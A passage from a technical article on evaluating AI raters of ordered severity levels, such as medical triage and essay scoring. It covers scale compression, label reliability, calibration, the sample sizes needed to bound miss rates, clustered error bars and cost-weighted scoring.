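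If every level has the same number of cases, 60% of this rater's errors go toward the centre, even though it has no preference for the centre. In the clock-drawing audit by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5 and the trained vision model each made about the same share of their errors in that direction, so the direction isn't evidence that either model avoids the extremes.

Accuracy by level is more informative. Noise alone makes a rater more accurate at the end levels than at the middle ones, so lower accuracy at the ends suggests that the rater is really compressing scores toward the middle. GPT-5 correctly scored 28% of the drawings at the two end levels, and its published error figures imply about 50% for the four levels between them.

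This comparison assumes that cases at every level are equally hard. ChatGPT Health was also less accurate at the end levels than at the levels between them, but the emergency level in its evaluation contained only two patients. The evaluator should check each end separately, because a rater that is harsh at every level loses accuracy at one end and may gain it at the other.

### Errors in the reference labels

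Mistakes by the human experts can make even a perfect system look compressed. The reliability of a set of labels is the share of their variation that comes from true differences between cases, with labelling errors making up the rest. If those errors are independent of the true levels, then

slope for a perfect rater = variance of true levels / variance of labels = reliability

Some cases have an extreme label only because an expert made an error. If the labels have a reliability of 0.8, the true level therefore rises by only 0.8 on average for each one-step increase in the label. A rater that always gives the true level would then have a slope of 0.8 against the labels.

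The problem is worst when the extreme level is rare. The invented 1,000-case test set used earlier to compare metrics has 280 cases at level 3 and 20 at level 4. Suppose experts label 5% of the level-3 cases as level 4, and 10% of the level-4 cases as level 3. Then 32 cases are labelled level 4, but 14 of them belong at level 3. A perfect system would have a measured recall of 56% on the most serious level. Drawing equal numbers of cases from each labelled level would not help, because the mistakes are in the labels.

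Using two independent sets of labels solves most of this. In the essay-grading audit, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by the first human rater's score and measured the gap between the model's score and the second rater's. The first rater's errors affect the sorting, but the second rater's errors are independent of it, so for a perfect model the gap would stay the same from weak essays to strong ones.

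The table shows how the gap changes per labelled level when both sets of labels have a reliability of 0.8. The compressing rater moves only 0.7 of a level for each true level, so its correct figure is −0.30.

| | Sorted by and compared with the same labels | Sorted by one set, compared with the other |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rater | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Compressing rater | −0.44 | −0.24 |

A single set of labels exaggerates compression, while the two-label method slightly understates it.

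Sunkavalli also ran the slope calculation on the two human raters as a placebo check. If the sorting created a false impression of compression, the gap between the humans should also fall from weak essays to strong ones. On the two essay sets where all 11 models compressed the scores, that gap rose, which is good evidence that the compression on those sets is real. The same check can't be run on the Brazilian essays because they have only one human score each.

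Each clock drawing also has only one label, but the trained vision model provides a control. Labelling errors lower the slopes of both this model and GPT-5, so the 0.049 difference between the slopes is better evidence of compression than GPT-5's slope alone.

The correction for unreliable labels is to relabel the cases, preferably with several experts, which improves the measurement but does not change the model. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, three independent labels, each with a reliability of 0.8, have a combined reliability of 0.92, which would raise a perfect rater's slope to 0.92. Neither audit checked this calculation by relabelling its cases and repeating the test.

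Averaging labels also helps less when people disagree about what counts as severe. For the cyberbullying comments that Bisharat and colleagues studied, agreement on the three severity levels was 0.19 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If that is roughly the reliability of one label, averaging all five labels would raise reliability only to about 0.54.

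### Uncertainty and rare levels

Real compression can also occur without a bias against extreme answers. Suppose a triage system gives a patient a 15% chance of belonging at B (doctor within weeks), 45% at C (doctor within 24–48 hours) and 40% at D (emergency department now). C is the most likely level and also the median, because B and C together have more than half of the probability. With the levels numbered 1 to 4, the mean is 3.25, which also rounds to C.

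Choosing the median minimizes mean absolute error, choosing the most likely level gives the most exact matches, and choosing the mean gives the lowest squared error. Yet among 100 such patients, 40 have emergencies, and the system sends none of them to the emergency department. Its recall on this group is zero even if its probabilities are exactly right.

At the top level, any uncertainty can only involve lower levels, so it always pulls the mean down. If B keeps its 15% probability, the mean rounds to D only when D's probability exceeds 65%.

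A rare level also starts from a low prior, the probability it has before the system considers the details of the case. Suppose a set of symptoms is 20 times as common among emergencies as among other cases. If 2% of patients have emergencies, a patient with these symptoms has a 29% chance of having one. If 25% do, the chance is 87%. A system with the right prior for everyday messages may therefore choose a lower level, and look compressed on a test set with equal numbers of cases at each level.

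Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, tested whether language models combine evidence with a prior in this way. Nine models estimated quantities such as the position of a marker on a line or the length of a conversation. The simplest Bayesian model of their answers is

estimate = w × observed value + (1 − w) × expected value

where the weight w is larger when the observation is more precise. Any w below 1 pulls the estimates toward the expected value, and w is also the slope of the estimates against the observed values.

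A slope below 1 could also come from a fixed habit, so the team checked whether the weight on the expected value rose when they blurred the images or gave the models a longer history. The models generally behaved as the Bayesian account predicts, and the more accurate ones tended to do so more consistently. But the models could see their own earlier answers within a session, so they had a range to drift toward. A chatbot that rates one patient per conversation has no such history, so its prior would have to come from training or the prompt.

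In 1910 the psychologist Harry Hollingworth reported the same drift in people, a "central tendency of judgment." When they reproduced movements of different lengths, they made the short ones too long and the long ones too short. Igor Douven's *A Bayesian perspective on Likert scales and central tendency* (2018), which Zhang and colleagues cite, applies Bayesian reasoning to agree–disagree survey scales. Human raters may also avoid the ends of a scale out of caution, even when they are sure of the answer.

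Textbook cases help distinguish reluctance to use the top severity level from uncertainty. A reluctant rater should avoid that level even in obvious cases, while an uncertain one should have trouble only with unclear cases. ChatGPT Health sent all its textbook emergencies to the emergency department, which counts against a general reluctance to recommend it.

Evaluators can also change how much information each case contains. If uncertainty causes the compression, more information should reduce it. Adding test results made ChatGPT Health much more accurate on home-care cases, which fits that explanation. But it missed diabetic ketoacidosis only when the message included the confirming blood results, so those errors need another explanation.

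### Reading out the probabilities

If a system is uncertain, the evaluator can ask what probability it assigns to each level instead of asking for a single answer. *TRACT* (2025), a paper on language models that grade text, explains that ordinary decoding implicitly minimizes the number of inexact answers. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (2024) uses several sampled responses to estimate the best answer for a chosen measure.

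Scoring from a model's probabilities has produced clear gains, but on other tasks. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025), models judged which of two responses people preferred. Judgments based on the mean of the model's distribution beat those based on its most likely answer in 92 of 120 comparisons. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that scores computed from probabilities usually outperform single decoded answers.

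Part of the advantage comes from breaking ties. When Llama-3.1-8B rated responses separately from 1 to 9, its most likely scores tied for 35% of pairs in one benchmark. Breaking ties does not help a system that has to put each patient at one level, and the rounded mean can miss more emergencies than the most likely answer does. For severity levels, the useful number is the probability that a case lies above the boundary. In the triage example, the mean still gives C, but the evaluator can now see the 40% chance of an emergency and decide whether it is high enough to act on. The section on weighting errors covers where to set the threshold.

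Reading out a model's score probabilities doesn't help much if the model is confidently wrong. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) compared two Llama models whose ratings of texts about immigration bunched on the same number. The larger model was much more confident, so averaging over its probabilities spread its ratings out less. Step-by-step reasoning can also concentrate the probabilities on fewer scores. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a brief explanation before its score, the spread of its score probabilities fell by more than half.

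Developers can adjust overconfident probabilities after training. Bisharat and colleagues did this with a 12-parameter formula fitted to annotators' labels. The formula closed 67% of the gap between the model's probabilities and the closest match to the annotators' judgments that sampling noise allows. A simpler adjustment that used only the majority labels closed half of the gap. Adjusting the probabilities helps moderators who use them, but it hardly affected the accuracy of the single severity level predicted for each item, as macro-F1 went from 0.685 to 0.682.

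### Hypotheses about training

Zhang and colleagues suggest that preference training may teach models to avoid extreme scores. Developers use this training to steer a model toward outputs that people prefer, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters dislike extreme scores, the model may learn to avoid them. The audit did not test this idea, because it did not compare models before and after preference training.

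Some indirect evidence supports this. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) compared answers to survey questions with odd and even numbers of options, since only an odd number allows a middle option. All but one of the RLHF models shifted more than the Llama 2 base models, which had no RLHF. But the RLHF models also reacted more strongly to changes that should not have mattered, so they may simply be more sensitive to how a question looks.

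Other studies suggest that training narrows a model's answers without necessarily moving them to the middle. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models matched target distributions less closely than their base versions did. Mistral's developers say its tuning included no RLHF stage, so RLHF cannot be the only cause. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) reports that the training stage that narrows answers most varies with the training recipe and model size.

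Scores that span a narrow range can also cluster at one end of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 models that rated chatbot responses gave mostly scores near the top. Responses that people had rejected scored only slightly lower than the ones they had chosen. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models always score toward the middle.

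A second hypothesis is that models see too few extreme cases in training. Zhang and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the language models had not been trained on the survey's labels and the test set was balanced. Neither point rules it out, since a model can learn from other text that extreme cases are rare, and a balanced test does not remove that bias. The vision model is better evidence against the hypothesis. It was trained on a survey where scores of 0 were very rare, yet it compressed the scale slightly less than GPT-5. Scarcity therefore need not cause strong compression, though developers can offset it by giving rare levels more weight.

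Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, found compression in all 18 open-weight models they tested on 1,000 school essays scored from 1 to 6. The models came from nine families, so the authors think a single training procedure is unlikely to be the cause. But different families may share methods, such as some form of preference training. A direct test would be to give the same severe cases to a base model and to versions of it from each later stage of training.

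The essay study also supports the simpler explanation that the models and the human raters judged the essays by different criteria. Human scores correlated with essay length at 0.73, compared with 0.42 for the median model. That model scored the shortest fifth of essays 0.52 points too high and the longest fifth 0.78 points too low. If people reward a feature that has little effect on a model's scores, those scores will rise less steeply than the human ones, even if the model has no bias against giving a 1 or a 6.

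### Training losses that respect the order

A developer who trains a classifier can penalize distant errors more than near ones. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, considers only the probability of the correct level. Polat, Ergenc and colleagues (2022), in *Class Distance Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss for Ulcerative Colitis Severity Estimation*, replaced it with

loss = −Σ log(1 − pᵢ) × |i − c|^α

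where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to level i, c is the correct level, and α controls how quickly the penalty grows with distance.

The experiment used images of inflamed bowels at four severity levels, the highest of which made up 7.7% of the images. With the new loss, quadratic weighted kappa rose from 0.83–0.84 to 0.86–0.87 across three types of network, and accuracy rose from about 76% to 77–79%. Ordinary kappa for separating the two milder levels from the two more severe ones rose from about 0.81 to 0.85–0.86. These averages do not show whether recall improved on the most severe level.

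It could even reduce that recall, because a model penalized more for distant errors can lower its expected penalty by choosing middle levels when it is uncertain. The benefit also varies between tasks. On the cyberbullying comments, Bisharat and colleagues found that four methods designed for ordered levels had macro-F1 scores between 0.587 and 0.674, below the 0.682 of a plain classifier.

### Calibration on human-scored cases

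When a model orders cases well but uses the scale differently from people, a small set of human-scored examples can be used to fit a conversion from the model's scores to the human scale. The simplest conversion adds a constant, which corrects general harshness but leaves the spacing between scores unchanged. A linear conversion can also stretch the scale.

Sunkavalli tested both on the Brazilian essays. Without calibration, the models' typical error (root mean squared error) was 191 points out of 1,000. A constant based on 10 human-scored essays reduced it to 167, and one based on 100 essays reduced it to 160. Linear conversion with 100 essays gave 154, but the sample was too small to show that it was better than the constant.

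Calibration helped less with individual decisions. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the harshest models, misclassified 57% of essays. Calibration on 100 essays reduced that to 26%. The share of essays wrongly failed fell from 56% to 10%, but the share wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%.

Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-scored essays to choose cut-points, the values at which one score ends and the next begins. The table shows the results on the remaining essays.

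| Method | Essays scored 5 or 6 by humans that got a 5 or 6 | Essays scored 1 by humans that got a 1 | Off by two or more points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, uncalibrated | 9% | 21% | 6.6% |
| Best model with cut-points | 53% | 54% | 19.6% |
| Average of three models with cut-points | 49% | 52% | 10.2% |
| Essay length alone with cut-points | 58% | 35% | 6.1% |
| Three models and essay length with cut-points | 71% | 45% | 3.2% |

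Cut-points made the best single model use the extreme scores, but nearly tripled its large errors. With cut-points, the model gave a 1, 5 or 6 to 32% of essays, while the human raters gave those scores to about 15%. An evaluator who checked only recall at the extremes would have considered the correction a success.

Adding essay length produced much better results because it gave the system new information about the human scores, but that information may have little to do with good writing. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length for consequential decisions, since students could earn a higher score just by writing more. The best of the four Claude models they also tested came close to the agreement between human raters, but on only 50 essays. About 7% of the full sample scored 5 or 6, so a set of that size would contain only three or four such essays.

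### Poor discrimination at the boundary

If a model gives two kinds of case the same scores, changing the cut-points cannot separate them. GPT-5's results at the top of the clock-drawing scale are an example. The approximate figures in the table follow from the model's published specificity.

| True score | GPT-5 gave 3 or lower | GPT-5 gave 4 | GPT-5 gave 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (100 drawings) | about 20 | about 54 | 26 |
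| 5 (100 drawings) | 18 | 60 | 22 |

The two rows are almost the same. If an evaluator changed every 4 from GPT-5 to a 5, recall on the true fives would rise from 22% to 82%, but about 80% of the true fours would also get a 5. The scale would look less compressed, but the scores would still not separate the two groups.

The model's probabilities might separate fours from fives better than its single answers do. To find out, an evaluator can compare the probability the model assigns to a 5 for drawings on each side of the boundary. If the two distributions largely overlap, the model needs better information or a better ability to use it. For a triage system, that could mean asking the patient another question. Scored examples in the prompt raised GPT-5's recall on the fives, but the published accuracy figures do not show how many fours it also started scoring as fives.

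## Collecting enough severe cases to measure

After adjusting a model's cut-points or retraining it, an evaluator still has to check whether it now finds more of the severe cases, but most test sets contain too few of them to tell.

### From a clean result to an upper bound

Suppose a system misses none of n severe cases. Its true miss rate may still be above zero, because a system with miss rate p gets through n independent cases without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

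(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of this "rule of three" in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, at a time when some were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out a death rate much above 3%, but can't rule out a rate of 2%.

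The table gives the number of severe cases that each claim needs. The last column assumes that 2% of cases are severe.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Severe cases, no misses | Severe cases, one miss | Random cases, no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10% | 29 | 46 | about 1,450 |
| Miss rate below 5% | 59 | 93 | about 2,950 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 | 473 | about 14,950 |

Showing a miss rate under 5% therefore takes about 60 severe cases without a miss, or about 3,000 randomly drawn cases. Because the number of severe cases in a random sample varies, the evaluator needs about 3,600 cases to be 95% sure of getting at least 59 severe ones.

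A test that allows no misses also fails many good systems. A system with a true miss rate of 1% has a 45% chance of missing at least one of 59 cases. A test of 153 cases that allows up to three misses supports the same claim, and this system would pass it 93% of the time. The evaluator has to set the number of cases and the number of allowed misses in advance, because someone who keeps adding cases until the result looks good will pass too many bad systems.

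*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to tests for harmful outputs. Ruling out a harm rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 prompts without a failure. A model with that rate would pass all 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, 59% of the time. Comparing two models takes even more data, about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%.

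The usual formula for error bars is unreliable when the sample is small and contains few or no errors. It estimates the standard error as √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the share correct out of n answers, so the estimate is zero when every answer is right. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested several methods on simulated benchmarks with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which standard software provides. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval is also safe, but somewhat wider than necessary. The figures in the table come from its one-sided version.

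### Sampling by level and weighting back

Stratified sampling, which draws cases separately from each severity level, provides enough severe cases at a reasonable cost. Suppose an evaluator can afford 400 labelled cases, and the four severity levels, from lowest to highest, make up 30%, 40%, 28% and 2% of cases in real use. Model X from the section on metrics catches 90% of the most serious cases. For this model, the two designs compare as follows.

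| | 400 random cases | 100 cases from each level |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cases at the top level | 8 | 100 |
| Standard error of recall on the top level | 10.6 points | 3.0 points |
| Standard error of overall accuracy | 2.0 points | 2.3 points |

The stratified design makes the estimate of recall on the top level more than three times as precise, and the estimate of overall accuracy only slightly less precise. Because the stratified sample has a different mix of severity levels from real use, the evaluator estimates real accuracy by weighting the recall at each level by that level's real share of cases. For model X, this changes the accuracy figure from 82.4%, the raw share of correct answers in the sample, to 80.0%.

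Nobody knows the true severity level of a case before an expert has labelled it, so evaluators sample on a rough substitute such as keywords. Each case then needs its own weight, equal to its probability of appearing in real use divided by its probability of appearing in the sample. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses these weights to correct for deliberate oversampling. The method requires the weights to be known and to have a fixed upper limit.

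An invented example shows why the weights matter. Of 100,000 patient messages, 5,000 contain an alarming keyword, and 1,500 of those are emergencies. The other 95,000 messages include 500 emergencies. A system catches 95% of the emergencies with a keyword and 60% of those without one, so its true recall is 86%.

An evaluator who samples 500 messages from each group will find about 150 emergencies with a keyword and two or three without. Pooling these cases without weights gives an estimated recall of 94%. The emergencies with a keyword are the obvious ones, which the system handles best.

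Weighting removes this bias but makes the estimate much less precise. Each message without a keyword stands for 190 real ones, while each message with a keyword stands for 10. If the sample contains three emergencies without a keyword, missing one lowers the estimated recall by about nine points. The evaluator should therefore draw more messages from the group without keywords, even though most of them will be mild. Weighting cannot correct for leaving that group out of the sample altogether.

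OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a much lower prevalence, estimating that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, finding 60 such messages would take a random sample of about 120,000.

OpenAI therefore also tests its models on conversations chosen because they are likely to produce bad responses. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an automated grader found that 91% of the new GPT-5 model's responses met the company's standards, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary traffic. The scores are useful for comparing versions, but nobody can reweight them to estimate a failure rate in real use without knowing how likely each kind of conversation was to be included in the test.

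### Repeated variants of one scenario

The formulas above assume independent cases. Answers to several versions of the same scenario are usually not independent, because a model that recognizes a stroke in one version will probably recognize it in the next.

ChatGPT Health's 128 correct answers on textbook emergencies came from four scenarios, each in two versions, with 16 variants of each version. The upper bound on its miss rate depends heavily on what counts as a case.

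| What counts as one case | Number of cases | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer | 128 | 2.3% |
| Each version of a scenario | 8 | 31% |
| Each scenario | 4 | 53% |

The 2.3% bound would be right if answers within a scenario were no more alike than answers to different scenarios. The 53% bound holds however similar they are, as long as the four scenarios are a random sample of textbook emergencies. The tool may well be much better than 53% suggests, but four scenarios are too few to show that. The same error-free result on 128 different emergencies, with one answer to each, would have justified the 2.3% bound.

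Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of answers per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same scenario. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the approximate number of independent cases that would carry the same information. We can't estimate ρ from the 128 answers because they were all correct, so there is no variation to measure. In the 64 answers to the asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis vignettes, the misses imply a ρ of roughly 0.6 within each group of 16 variants. The design effect is then about 10, so the 64 answers carry about as much information as six independent ones.

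Kaur recommends this calculation as a guide but advises against putting the reduced number into the exact interval formula, which requires a count of real independent trials. A better option is a model that includes the correlation, such as the beta-binomial, which lets the miss rate vary between scenarios.

When a system makes some errors, the evaluator can calculate a clustered standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that, slightly simplified, is

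standard error = √( Σ over scenarios of (sum of (score − average score) within the scenario)² ) / n

If a scenario's answers are all better or all worse than average, their deviations add up before being squared, which increases the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Miller suggests reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for these calculations.

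The evaluator can also estimate the interval with a bootstrap by scenario. A computer draws whole scenarios at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original test, then calculates recall on that set. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Drawing individual answers instead would repeat the mistake of treating answers from the same scenario as independent.

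Both methods can be applied to all six of ChatGPT Health's emergency scenarios, where 159 of its 192 responses (82.8%) were correct.

| Method | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|
| 192 independent answers | 77% to 88% |
| Clustered standard error, six scenarios | 57% to 108% |
| Bootstrap by scenario | 54% to 100% |

The impossible 108% is a sign that six scenarios are too few for the clustered formula. Bowyer and colleagues found that the formula gives unreliable intervals when there are few clusters. The bootstrap also fails when a small sample has no missed cases. For the four textbook scenarios, every resampled set would have a recall of 100%, so the interval would have no width.

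A mixed model handles the problem by giving each scenario its own level of difficulty:

log-odds of a miss = overall level + effect of the condition + scenario effect

Ramaswamy and colleagues used models of this kind to test whether race, sex or a relative's opinion changed the tool's answers. Repeated variants suit such questions because each patient serves as their own comparison. They are much less useful for estimating how often the tool misses emergencies in general. With only a few scenarios, a mixed model cannot estimate well how much difficulty varies between them. A Bayesian version can still produce an interval, but the result will depend heavily on the evaluator's starting assumptions.

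Running the same case repeatedly has a similar limit. It shows how consistent the model is on that case but doesn't reduce the variation between cases. In one of Miller's examples, where questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, collecting two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

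A test can have both clustered data and too few severe cases. In *Do LLMs Reliably Identify Correct Information Units in Aphasic Discourse?*, Pittman, Medina-Santos and colleagues (2026) had language models judge which words carried relevant information in speech transcripts, most of them from people with aphasia, a language disorder. The 1,893 words came from only 16 transcripts, and only 11 were in the severe group. The paper says that results for this group should not be interpreted, yet its abstract reports "the weakest results in more severe aphasia", a claim that only the moderate group could support.

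### Severe cases of different kinds

Sixty stroke cases would satisfy the rule of three, but only for strokes. If the four textbook scenarios had been the whole emergency test, ChatGPT Health would have had a perfect score and nobody would have seen its errors on asthma. Kaur makes the general point that finding no errors on one kind of case doesn't limit how often a system could fail on another, unless there is reason to think the two are alike.

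For a triage system, the severe cases should vary in diagnosis, stage of illness, how typical the symptoms are, and how clearly the patient describes them. The evaluator should report textbook cases separately from cases near the lower edge of the severity level, so each group needs enough cases of its own. If an evaluator divides 60 emergencies equally among six kinds, each kind has only 10 cases, and finding no misses in those 10 still leaves an upper bound of 26% on the miss rate for that kind.

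Li and colleagues estimate the chance that the next case will reveal a new kind of failure. They build on the Good–Turing estimate, an idea from ecology. If many species in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more that have not appeared at all. Similarly, if 8 of 100 observed failures are the only ones of their kind, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about 8%.

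Their own method gives an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it, so testing can stop as soon as the bound is low enough. They tried it on recorded sessions of AI coding agents, whose failures they had grouped into 538 kinds. It took about 3,000 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. The result depends on how failures are grouped. A developer who puts every missed emergency in a single category will soon stop finding new kinds of failure, but will learn little about which patients the system misses.

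### Labelling cases near a boundary

Cases close to the emergency boundary are the most informative and the hardest to label. At least three experts should label each case independently, without seeing the system's answer or each other's. It helps to ask them what action is needed ("does this patient need to be in hospital today?") as well as which severity level applies. The experts can discuss disagreements and settle them afterwards, but the evaluator should keep the original votes. The evaluator should also report agreement separately for each boundary, because high overall agreement can hide frequent disagreement at the boundary that matters most.

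Even specialists often disagree. OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a model's response to a sensitive conversation was desirable. Raters guessing at random between two answers would agree about half the time.

A few wrong labels can ruin a test that allows no misses. If 2% of the cases labelled as emergencies are really milder, a set of 60 has a 70% chance of containing at least one of them. A perfect system would put that case at its true level, and the test would count that as a miss. Experts should therefore review the misses, mixed with a similar number of answers scored as correct so that they cannot tell which are which. If they review only the misses, every correction they make will be in the system's favor.

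Experts should rarely accept a range of two levels that spans the emergency boundary, because an answer that misses the emergency would still count as correct. A peer reviewer asked Ramaswamy and colleagues whether their even split between cases with and without ranges was simply a result of the physicians' review. An evaluator can avoid such questions by setting the rule for ranges in advance and reporting how many cases received a range. For most disputed cases, evaluators learn more by keeping the majority label and reporting results separately for unanimous and split votes.

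### The forecaster's dilemma

A system that always raises the alarm gets a perfect score on a test made up only of severe cases. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that testing only on severe cases also affects scores that measure the size of an error.

They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each drawn from a bell curve whose center changed from case to case. A "perfect" forecaster knew the center each time. A second forecaster always predicted the long-run average, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to every perfect forecast. Lower scores in the table are better.

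| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes | Threshold-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 | 0.018 |
| Long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest outcomes. If forecasts are scored only on disasters, a forecaster does well by always predicting one. The effect is strongest when outcomes are hard to predict, since a forecaster with good information can recognize most extreme cases without exaggerating.

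The last column comes from a threshold-weighted scoring rule, which scores forecasts given as probabilities. For ordered levels, the same idea gives

score for one case = Σₖ wₖ × (predicted probability of being above boundary k − [y > k])²

where y is the true level and [y > k] is 1 for a case truly above boundary k and 0 otherwise. The evaluator gives large weights wₖ to the boundaries that matter and small or zero weights to the rest. Every case counts, including the mild ones, so needless alarms make the score worse.

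Suppose 2% of cases are emergencies, and the emergency boundary has a weight of 1 while all other boundaries have a weight of 0. System A predicts an emergency with certainty every time. System B gives true emergencies a probability of 60% and all other cases 1%. A scores a perfect 0 on emergencies alone and B scores 0.16, but on all cases A scores 0.98 and B scores 0.003.

Threshold weighting ranks forecasters fairly but does not make up for having too few severe cases. In several of Lerch and colleagues' simulations, statistical tests based on unweighted scores detected the better forecaster at least as reliably as tests based on weighted scores.

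Many triage systems give a single level without probabilities. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious remedy for single-valued forecasts, but *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) later provided one. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths developed a version for ordered warning levels in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021). Their version penalizes both misses and false alarms at each boundary. The next section covers how to choose the penalties.

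Separate targets for misses and false alarms are simpler, but they can also distort decisions. According to Taggart and colleagues, the Australian Bureau of Meteorology aims each year to detect at least 70% of fire weather events and to keep false alarms to at most 40% of warnings. If detection is comfortably above target late in the year but false alarms are over the limit, forecasters would have the best chance of meeting both targets by warning only when they are nearly certain. The public would then get fewer warnings for the same level of danger.

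### False alarms when severe cases are rare

Mild cases are also necessary for estimating precision, the share of alarms that are real. Take a system with 95% recall on emergencies that raises a false alarm in 10% of other cases. If 2% of 10,000 patients have emergencies, the results are:

| | Patients | Sent to the emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 200 | 190 |
| Other cases | 9,800 | 980 |
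| **All patients** | **10,000** | **1,170** |

Only 190 of the 1,170 alarms, or 16%, are real. In a test set where half the cases are emergencies, the same system would have a precision of 90%. An evaluator who has oversampled severe cases therefore has to recalculate precision with the real share of emergencies, π:

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false alarm rate)

For half of its alarms to be real at 2% prevalence, the system would have to cut its false alarm rate from 10% to about 1.9%. Measuring a rate that low takes hundreds of milder cases, and those cases need to be as varied as the severe ones. If most are colds and sore throats, the test will underestimate how often the system sends people to hospital for conditions that only resemble emergencies, such as Bell's palsy.

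## Weighting errors by their consequences

The system in the last example sends about five people to the emergency department needlessly for every real emergency it catches. Whether that is too many depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than a wasted trip. Evaluators can quantify that judgment by giving each kind of error a weight.

### The cost matrix and the threshold rule

A cost matrix has the same layout as a confusion matrix, but each cell shows the harm from an error instead of a count. The matrix below uses invented values for the four triage levels, from A (monitor at home) to D (emergency department now). Rows are the true levels and columns are the system's answers.

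| True level | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 13 | 12 | 10 | 0 |

Each level of over-classification carries a penalty of 1, and sending an emergency patient to a doctor within 24–48 hours carries a penalty of 10. The expected penalty for an answer is the average of the penalties in its column, weighted by the probability of each true level.

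The patient in the section on causes had a 15% chance of belonging at B, 45% at C and 40% at D. The most likely level, the median and the rounded mean all pointed to C. The expected costs point to D:

answer C: 0.40 × 10 + 0.15 × 1 = 4.15

answer D: 0.45 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0.75

Answers A and B would cost 6.70 and 5.70.

For a single boundary, there is a simple rule. Let p be the probability that the case belongs above the boundary, c_under the cost of wrongly putting it below, and c_over the cost of wrongly putting it above. The lower answer has an expected cost of p × c_under, and the higher answer has one of (1 − p) × c_over. The higher answer is at least as good when

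p ≥ c_over / (c_over + c_under)

If a missed emergency is 10 times as bad as a needless trip, the threshold for sending a patient to hospital is a 1/11 chance of an emergency, or about 9%. At a ratio of 4 to 1 it is 20%, and at 100 to 1 it is about 1%. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50%, which is the rule that mean absolute error rewards. Conversely, a clinic that sends patients to hospital only when the chance of an emergency reaches 20% is implicitly treating a missed emergency as four times as bad as a needless trip.

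The rule needs probabilities that match how often emergencies occur. If a system gives each patient in a group a 9% chance of an emergency but only 2% of them have one, it will send too many people to hospital.

Applying the rule to each boundary separately can also give contradictory answers. Suppose a patient has a 75% chance of belonging at B, 5% at C and 20% at D. The 20% is above the 9% threshold for D, which favors D. But in the matrix above, putting a C case at B costs only twice as much as the reverse, so the threshold between B and C is 33%. The patient has only a 25% chance of belonging above that boundary, which favors B. Comparing the expected costs of all four answers resolves the contradiction, because D has the lowest at 1.55, while B has 2.50.

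### Adding up costs by boundary

Each penalty in the matrix is the sum of the weights of the boundaries between the answer and the correct level. If the answer is too high, each boundary adds 1. If it is too low, the lowest boundary adds 1, the middle one 2 and the top one 10. An emergency placed at B is on the wrong side of the top two boundaries, so its penalty is 12.

Mean absolute error is the sum of the boundary error rates with equal weights. To weight them by consequence, an evaluator splits each rate into its two directions:

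expected cost per case = Σₖ (uₖ × mₖ + oₖ × fₖ)

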